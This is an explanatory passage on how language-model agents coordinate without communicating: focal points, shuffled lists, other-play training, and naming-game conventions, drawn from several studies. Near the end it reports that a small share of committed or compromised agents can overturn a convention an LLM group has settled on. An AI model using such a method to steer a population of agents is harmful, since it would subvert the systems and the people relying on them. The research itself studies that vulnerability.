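Most models switched to 1, which few had named before but stands out as the smallest positive whole number. If they had only been following habit, they would have kept saying 7 and 42. Two answers drawn at random from the whole pool would agree about 26% of the time in the first column and 65% in the second.

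The change can also make a simple problem harder. When asked for a letter, models trying to match said E 50% and A 46% of the time. E is the most common letter in English text, and A comes first in the alphabet. Each is a good focal point, but the models split between them, so two answers from the pool would agree only about 46% of the time. People said A 73% of the time, so two of their answers would agree about 54% of the time.

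The instructions to match also told models to think thoroughly, while the plain question did not, so thinking might have caused the increase. To check this, Ballestero and colleagues added the same request to think to the plain question and repeated it with the 14 models that were still available. Agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%, compared with an average of 73% when the same models were trying to match. When both prompts asked for thinking, the instruction to match seems to have raised agreement by about 28 percentage points, twice the increase in the main results.

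The models' written reasoning also fits this, since when trying to match they mostly discussed which answer the other player would find obvious or which one was special. Written reasoning doesn't always show what determined an answer, so the changed answers are better evidence. Together, the reasoning and the changed answers suggest that shared habits explain much, but not all, of the models' success.

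When the researchers told the models that the other player was a copy, agreement rose by only about 2 percentage points in the matching game and fell by only about 2 in the differing game.

### Lists in different orders

Agents often choose from a list, where an item's position can serve as another focal point. Two agents that both take the first item will always match if their lists are in the same order, but only by chance if each list is shuffled separately.

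In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 models on lists from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models had to pick any option, guess what a partner had chosen, or choose the same option as a partner. The researchers multiplied the agreement rate by the number of options, so random choices score 1 and perfect agreement on a list of five scores 5.

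On the Nottingham questions, people scored 1.20 when picking an answer and 2.18 when trying to match each other. A group of large Llama models scored 2.21 and 2.50, and a group of large Qwen models scored 1.99 and 2.14. The models agreed much more than people did when picking, but their scores rose far less when they tried to match. When the researchers pooled models from several families, people were clearly better than the models at matching on these questions.

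Aharon and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model, at low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning didn't help it match, and could even make it worse. Its reasoning grew more elaborate, but the model often ended up picking the first item in a list that the researchers had put in random order. Models often explained that another language model would probably do the same.

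It is sensible to guess that the other model will choose the first option, but this helps only if both models see the list in the same order. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other mostly chose Florida, while the models almost always chose whichever place came first. When the researchers told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada.

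The next table shows how often two agents would choose the same place under different rules:

| Rule | Both see the same order | Separately shuffled lists |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 20% | 20% |
| Both take the first place listed | 100% | 20% |
| Both take Ontario | 100% | 100% |

With separate shuffles, taking the first item is no better than choosing at random. The Ontario rule still works because it depends on what the places are, which shuffling doesn't change.

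The position of the options may also have raised some of the models' scores in this study. Each model answered a question 30 times in each of three random orders, so two of those 90 answers drawn at random come from the same order about a third of the time. A model that always took the first of five options would agree with itself about 46% of the time and score 2.3, compared with 1 if the options were reshuffled for each answer. A score of 2.3 is higher than the average for people in Nottingham who were trying to match.

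The agents must have the same list and know that they do. An agent that suspects its partner's list is in a different order has no reason to pick the first item. *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, a paper on coordination between people, therefore describes players as needing "common knowledge" of what makes a label stand out, which means that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

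A developer can use a shared order to get both coordination and fairness. Suppose a program shuffles the five servers for each file, shows both agents the same shuffled list, and tells them so. If both take the first server, they always match, and over many files each server gets a fifth of the work. Permutation averaging within each agent would also give each server a fifth, but the two halves of a file would end up on the same server only 20% of the time.

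### When people and models notice different things

Focal points that work between models can fail between a model and a person. Aharon and colleagues included a question with the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who were trying to match mostly chose 2000, which begins with a different digit and sounds like a new era. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. Choosing the only prime would work well between two players who both thought of it, but few people would think of it.

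Another list offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The models did slightly better, at 2.80, when they weren't trying to match.

Timing can also make a difference. When Ballestero and colleagues asked open questions, people trying to match most often named November as the month, perhaps because they took part on November 24. Models most often named January.

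When Aharon and colleagues combined GPT-oss-120B's answers with those of people trying to match, the score was lower than for people alone, by 0.87 in Nottingham and 0.54 in Amsterdam. Telling the model that both players were from Nottingham, and asking it to choose as people there would, reduced the Nottingham difference to 0.49. A developer whose agent has to meet a person somewhere should probably test it with people, since an agent that succeeds with copies of itself may not succeed with them.

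### When agents have to differ

*Coordinated divergence* means that agents succeed by choosing different options without communicating. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can study either résumés or recommendation letters, which are equally informative. If both study the same documents, they make the same mistakes and compete for the same people, and 69% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 73% if one studies résumés and the other letters.

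In the experiment, models seemed to understand what giving different answers required. They mostly reasoned about finding an obscure answer, but two copies often thought of the same one. When asked for a month, the models said "September" 30% of the time, compared with about 8% if they had chosen uniformly. When asked for a shape, they said "pentagon" 20% of the time.

The models had plenty of alternatives to choose from. When asked for 100 valid answers, most could list nearly that many, except on questions with fewer possible answers. Ballestero and colleagues then told each model to pick one answer at random from its own list. Copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were told to differ. Models therefore do better when given a method than when they have to find one themselves. Having a program draw the random number would work better still, since two uniform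 choices from the same 100 answers agree only 1% of the time.

Trying to predict the other agent can backfire in these games. Suppose two copies of a model are choosing between a red ball and a blue one, and they want to pick different balls. Each predicts that the other will take the red ball, so each takes the blue one. On the next turn, they may both switch to red and pick the same ball again.

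Yuan and colleagues tested this with two copies of a Qwen model that had to take eight targets, such as colored balls, within ten turns. In one version, an agent could take a ball only if the other agent chose a different one. In another, both had to choose the same ball on the same turn. The first version is hard for agents that use the same probabilities. Even if both choose uniformly from the remaining balls each turn, they have only a 27% chance of taking all eight in four turns without a collision (7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2).

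The researchers called one agent the Leader and the other the Follower. In an early test at temperature zero, these names alone didn't help, and no pair finished the version that required different balls. Both agents still chose the same obvious ball, because the word "Leader" didn't indicate which balls were the Leader's.

A longer prompt solved the problem. It told each agent to work out whether a target needed one agent or both, put the targets in a standard order, and take the share that went with its role. For example, the Leader might take the first remaining ball and the Follower the second. This table shows how often pairs took all eight targets:

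| Method | Must choose different targets | Must choose the same target |
|---|---|---|
| Reason about the scene, then act | 41% | 97% |
| Predict the other agent, then respond | 73% | 87% |
| Divide the targets by role | 99% | 100% |

In the version that required different targets, agents that divided the targets by role still took nothing on 15% of turns, but they recovered in time.

Recent models can also use a difference in roles without such a prompt. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single rounds of various games. They rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like coordination. A score of 0 means the players did as well as in an equilibrium where both use the same strategy, and 1 means the best possible joint result. In games that reward choosing different actions, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at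 least 0.86, while several small open-weight models, such as Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Two copies with nothing to tell them apart seem unlikely to score as well as GPT-5.6 Luna did, so its copies probably used the fact that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2.

Agents that use their roles to pick different options need a shared order, just as agents that use position to pick the same option do. If the Leader takes the first of five items and the Follower takes the second, they never pick the same item when their lists are in the same order, but they do 20% of the time when each list is shuffled separately. The agents can avoid this by sorting their lists alphabetically before they choose, provided that both lists use the same names.

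## Levers without shared names, and groups that settle on a name

Agents that match by naming an obvious city, or by taking the first item in a shared list, need names or an order they both know. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask what two agents should do when they have neither. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9, but the strangers earn nothing unless they pull the same lever. Both know what each lever pays, but they have no common way to tell the nine equal levers apart. The lever one calls number 3 might be number 7 to the other.

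| What both players do | Chance that they match | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pull any of the ten levers at random | 10% | 0.10 |
| Pull one of the nine 1.0 levers at random | 11% | 0.11 |
| Pull the 0.9 lever | 100% | 0.90 |

The players do best by always choosing the 0.9 lever, even though it pays least. If each player pulls it with probability s and otherwise picks among the other nine at random, their expected payoff is 0.9s² + (1 − s)²/9, which is highest when s is 1. This lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.12. If all ten levers paid 1.0, the players could expect no more than 0.10, so making one lever slightly worse raises their highest expected payoff ninefold.

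Invariance requires only that a player be equally likely to pull each of the nine levers with equal payoffs. The player can still favor the tenth lever because its payoff is different, so the best policy that ignores labels is to pull that 0.9 lever every time.

Choosing the 0.9 lever works only if the partner reasons the same way. With a partner who always pulls some unknown 1.0 lever, choosing the 0.9 lever earns nothing, while guessing among the other nine earns 0.11 on average.

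### Why separately trained agents fail to match

Developers often train game-playing programs by *self-play*, in which a program plays with a copy of itself and adjusts its choices to raise its score. Suppose that early in training the program happens to pull lever 3 slightly more often than the others. Lever 3 then produces slightly more matches, so training strengthens the habit until both copies always pull it and earn 1.0. A second training run, with different random starting values, might settle on lever 8. If the programs from these two runs play together, they earn nothing because they pull different levers, even though each earns 1.0 with its own copy.

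Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where this problem doesn't arise. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal strategies do equally well against an optimal opponent, but in cooperative games two optimal strategies can be useless together. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right. If each training run picks a side at random, robots from different runs crash half the time.

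### Training with a relabeled partner

Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, trains an agent to do well with a partner that uses the same strategy under different labels. Let π¹ and π² be the two players' policies, meaning their rules for choosing actions, and let J(π¹, π²) be their expected score. Let Φ be the set of the game's symmetries, which are the relabelings of its states, actions and observations that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead looks for the policies with the highest value of

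J_OP(π) = average over all φ in Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of rearranging the nine equal levers. A policy of always pulling lever 3 scores 0.11 on average, because a relabeled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. Always pulling the 0.9 lever scores 0.9, since no symmetry moves that lever. In 30 training runs, other-play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 with partners from any run.

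Hu and colleagues prove that J_OP is also the score of two players who each relabel their policy at random, independently of each other:

1. Applying the same symmetry φ₁ to both players changes nothing, because the game is the same under any symmetry. So J(π¹, φ(π²)) equals J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ(π²))).
2. As in the proof for permutation averaging, following every φ with φ₁ gives each symmetry exactly once. The second player's relabeling is therefore uniformly random whatever φ₁ is.
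3. Averaging over φ₁ as well gives two independent random relabelings, one for each player.

Randomly relabeling the options makes a policy equally likely to choose any of the interchangeable ones, so other-play in effect searches for the best policy that ignores labels. It averages over relabelings during training, whereas permutation averaging does so afterward. Averaging a finished self-play agent that always pulls lever 3 would spread its choices evenly over nine levers, for an expected reward of 0.11. An agent trained with relabeled partners can learn to pull the tenth lever instead.

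In practice, the software gives each agent its own random relabeling at the start of every training game.

### Hints about colored cards

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They build five stacks, one for each color, by playing cards in numerical order, and can score up to 25 points. Players can use a limited supply of hints to tell their partner which of the partner's cards have a certain color or number. Three mistakes end the game. Swapping the colors throughout leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues treated rearrangements of the colors as the game's symmetries.

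They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random starting values and the design of the network:

| Training method | Score with partner from the same run | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The differences in the second column can't be predicted from the first. One self-play agent would hint at a particular color to tell its partner to discard a card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as telling it to play a different card. Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable. On its own, this task improved play with unfamiliar partners slightly more than other-play's color relabeling did, and combining the two worked best.

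Relabeling the colors can't remove every private code. An agent that uses a hint about any color to mean "play your fifth card" treats all colors alike, so relabeling them doesn't change the code. One of the other-play agents had learned this code.

Other-play agents also did better than self-play agents when playing with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with each kind of agent, and averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. A game ended if the players made three mistakes, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but the researchers used each deck of cards once with each agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

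Other-play requires the developer to know a game's symmetries. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a simpler method that doesn't. They used ordinary self-play but gave agents a large bonus for spreading their probabilities over many actions. After training, each agent took its most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, agents paired with separately trained partners scored 24.45 with the large bonus, compared with 15.45 with a small one. They prove that in an idealized setting a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike.

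The bonus can also prevent agents from learning the best label-blind policy. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal, show Bob the animal for a deduction of points, or give up and earn 1 point. Self-play agents learn to use the light, but half learn that "on" means cat and half that it means dog. The best label-blind policy is to show the animal, which earns 7 points if the deduction is 3. If the deduction is 8, this policy still earns 2 points, but agents with a large bonus learn to give up and earn 1, because Bob's guesses during training are too random to make up for the deduction.

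### Repeat or switch after a match

Treutlein and colleagues formalized the problem of coordinating without shared labels as the *label-free coordination problem*. Several developers receive the same game, but each copy has its states, actions and observations renumbered at random. The developers all use the same training algorithm. Each trains a full team alone and keeps one agent from it, and these agents then play together. The problem is to find the algorithm that gives them the highest average score.

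Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the solution, but they assumed that only one policy could have the highest other-play score. Treutlein and colleagues give a counterexample with two levers and two rounds. The players earn 1 point for pulling the same lever and lose 1 for pulling different ones. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

Without shared labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they fail to match, they can only choose at random again. But if they do match, they can coordinate in the second round, either by both pulling the same lever again or by both switching to the other one:

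| The two agents' policies | Second round after a match | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Both repeat | They match | 0.5 |
| Both switch | They match | 0.5 |
| One repeats, one switches | They never match | −0.5 |

"Repeat" and "switch" both have the highest possible other-play score. Relabeling the levers doesn't reveal that the two policies conflict, because it applies to the whole game and "the lever we just pulled" means the same thing under any labels. If half of training runs learn "repeat" and half learn "switch", agents from different runs score zero on average, which is no better than choosing at random in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such conflicts may partly explain why basic other-play lost more than 8 points in Hanabi when agents from different runs played together.

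Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule that ranks whole policies without using labels. Each developer trains up to 32 teams and records how they play, replacing each lever's name with a number that shows when it first appeared. Pulling levers "3, 3" or "7, 7" is recorded as "0, 0", while "3, 7" is recorded as "0, 1". All the developers use the same function to score each record, and each keeps the policy with the highest average score. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with a suitable rule of this kind solves the label-free coordination problem.

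Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless find the solution unsatisfactory. The scoring function is a randomly initialized neural network, so the developers have to agree on something arbitrary in advance, which they were supposed to avoid. The researchers propose letting developers share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, but admit that this boundary is vague.

"Repeat what worked" seems general enough for developers to reach independently. In *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990), players of repeated coordination games use precedents as focal points. In the two-lever game, the players first choose the same lever by luck, but that match gives both of them the same reason to choose it again.

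### Looking at the same card

Some games have no odd lever and no earlier match to build on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which two agents have to pick the same one of five cards. During training, each agent sees the cards in its own random arrangement and colors. Other-play stops the agents from learning "always pick red", but it gives them nothing to use instead, so they match only 20% of the time, even with partners from the same training run. The high-bonus method does no better with unfamiliar partners.

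People in this position might watch where the other person is looking. Benintendi and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, gives agents a similar ability. Before choosing, each agent goes through seven steps, and at each step it receives a map of where the other's neural network focused on the previous one. Because the agents see different arrangements during training, the software translates each map into the receiver's arrangement. Training also rewards each agent for focusing on the cards its partner will focus on next. The agents gradually settle on one card, which can differ from game to game.

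Agents from separate training runs matched 82% of the time with this method. When the researchers removed the relabeling, the shared maps or the reward for focusing on the same cards, the rate fell to about 20%. Without the relabeling, agents still matched perfectly with partners from their own run, which suggests that they had gone back to private conventions.

The new agents had a communication channel that the other-play agents lacked, so the result doesn't show that attention works better than other signals. Agents trained without relabeling also had a channel, so the result does show that a channel isn't enough by itself. The method also helped in a kitchen game where only one agent knew the recipe, but the gain was smaller, from 117 points with other-play to 132. The agents' fields of view overlapped in only about two-thirds of the steps. Training requires software that identifies the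 relevant objects. Benintendi and colleagues haven't tested the agents with people.

### How a group settles on a name

Larger groups can also turn chance agreements into a lasting convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025), using the *naming game*, which researchers had already used with people. In the main version, 24 copies of a language model meet in random pairs. Each chooses one of ten letters as a name, without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy's prompt describes what happened in its last five games but doesn't mention that the copy belongs to a group. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for each copy before every game.

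At the start, agents that choose uniformly match 10% of the time and lose 35 points per game on average. Suppose two agents both happen to say K. Each remembers K as a success and uses it with its next partner. If that partner says something else, the partner may switch to K in its next game. As more agents use K, it succeeds more often, so more agents adopt it.

The researchers measured these habits in Llama 3.1 70B using only two letters, Q and M. The model repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after one success and switched letters 97.3% of the time after one failure. In the ten-letter game, several names were about equally common at first, and then one became dominant. In three of the four models tested, every agent in the group was using the same name by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a name.

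Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have included such experiments and that the models may be reproducing the known result. The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which name will win. When they asked models about the prompt, every answer was based on a two-player game, whereas research on the naming game is mostly about large groups. A model may well have learned from its training data that repeating a success is sensible, but it still needs to learn from its partners which name to repeat.

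### Names that win more often than others

Ashery and colleagues found that some of the ten letters won much more often than others, although equally good letters should each win about equally often over many experiments. Sometimes the cause was a preference each agent had from the start. When agents could use any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly began with A, and the group always settled on A.

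Other preferences appeared only after the agents had played a few games. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from an even split. After two failed games, the results were different:

| What the agent remembers | Chooses Q | Chooses M |
|---|---|---|
| Said Q to a partner who said M, then M to a partner who said Q | 45% | 55% |
| Said M to a partner who said Q, then Q to a partner who said M | 15% | 85% |

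The second memory is the first with the letters swapped. An agent that ignored the letters themselves would therefore choose M 45% of the time in the second row, but Llama chose it 85% of the time. Its bias toward M appeared only when the researchers swapped the letters throughout its memory, and a test of its first choice did not detect it.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended this to 11 word pairs and much larger groups. They recorded four models' choice probabilities for every possible memory and used these probabilities to simulate the agents. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there was none. Single agents from the four models had nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "his" and "her", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents tended to settle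 on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups tended to settle on "his".

Small groups could settle on either word because a few chance matches at the start decided the outcome. In large groups, these chance effects averaged out, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That threshold size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such an outcome shouldn't count as a norm, since repeating the experiment never produces a different one. The agents still benefit from agreeing, but their shared bias determines which word they choose.

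When agents all see the same list of names, they can agree simply by picking the first one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with 12 open-weight models and at first showed every agent the same list. In the five models with detailed records, the first 20 pairs all matched, always on the first name listed. When each agent got its own shuffled list, groups of these five models needed between 75 and 129 games to agree, compared with at most 50 before. They still agreed on the same name in each run. Much of the original speed therefore came from the shared order, but the agents also shared a preference for certain names.

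### Changing an established name

Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly groups held to a convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only successes with one name, and added *committed* agents that always used the other. Each meeting between a committed agent and an ordinary one failed, which gave the ordinary agent a reason to switch. When there were enough committed agents, the whole group switched to their name.

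The number of committed agents needed to replace a group's name depended on the model and on which name the group already used. It ranged from 2% of the group with Llama 3 70B, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2 70B. Names that tended to win from a fresh start were harder to dislodge. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents, so a model's bias can eventually overturn a convention that every agent has only seen succeed.

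Experiments with people have put the share of a group needed to change its convention at about 25%. Bin Tareaf could estimate this threshold for seven models, and none fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. It was 20% for two models and at least 30% for the other five. People's behavior is therefore a poor guide to how many compromised agents could change a convention among language models.

### When a new name changes the game

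Before the first game, the names Q and M are interchangeable. Once everyone uses Q, an agent earns 100 points for saying Q and loses 50 for saying M. The letter now predicts what the partner will say.

Some relabelings are still arbitrary after a group has settled on Q, but others aren't:

| Change | What an agent that follows its memory does |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the list of names | Says Q and matches |
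| Swap Q and M for all agents, including in their memories | Says M, as everyone else now does, and matches |
| Swap Q and M in one agent's memory only | Says M while the others say Q, and fails |

Only the third change gives the agent false information about its partners. A relabeling is therefore arbitrary only if it also changes the names in the history. The same is true in the two-lever game. The levers are interchangeable before the first round, but after a match, one of them is the lever that both players pulled. *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020) analyzes how players' choices change a game's symmetries in this way.

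Permutation averaging can preserve or destroy a convention, depending on what the researcher relabels. Suppose a researcher rotates the meanings of the ten letters but leaves the agent's memory unchanged. The agent says "Q" every time, but "Q" stands for a different name in each rotation, so averaging spreads its choice evenly over the names and the convention is lost.

If the researcher also renames the letters in the memory and translates the answers back, the convention survives, and averaging removes only the agent's bias toward particular letters. In the Llama example, the agent matched its latest partner's letter 45% of the time when that letter was Q and 85% of the time when it was M. Averaging the two gives 65% for either letter, so the agent still responds to its partner but no longer favors M.

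Unlike the rest of the group, a newcomer with no memory has no reason to prefer any of the ten names. Unless someone tells it the convention, it has about a 10% chance of matching in its first game. In that game it sees its partner say Q, which gives it a reason to say Q next time.
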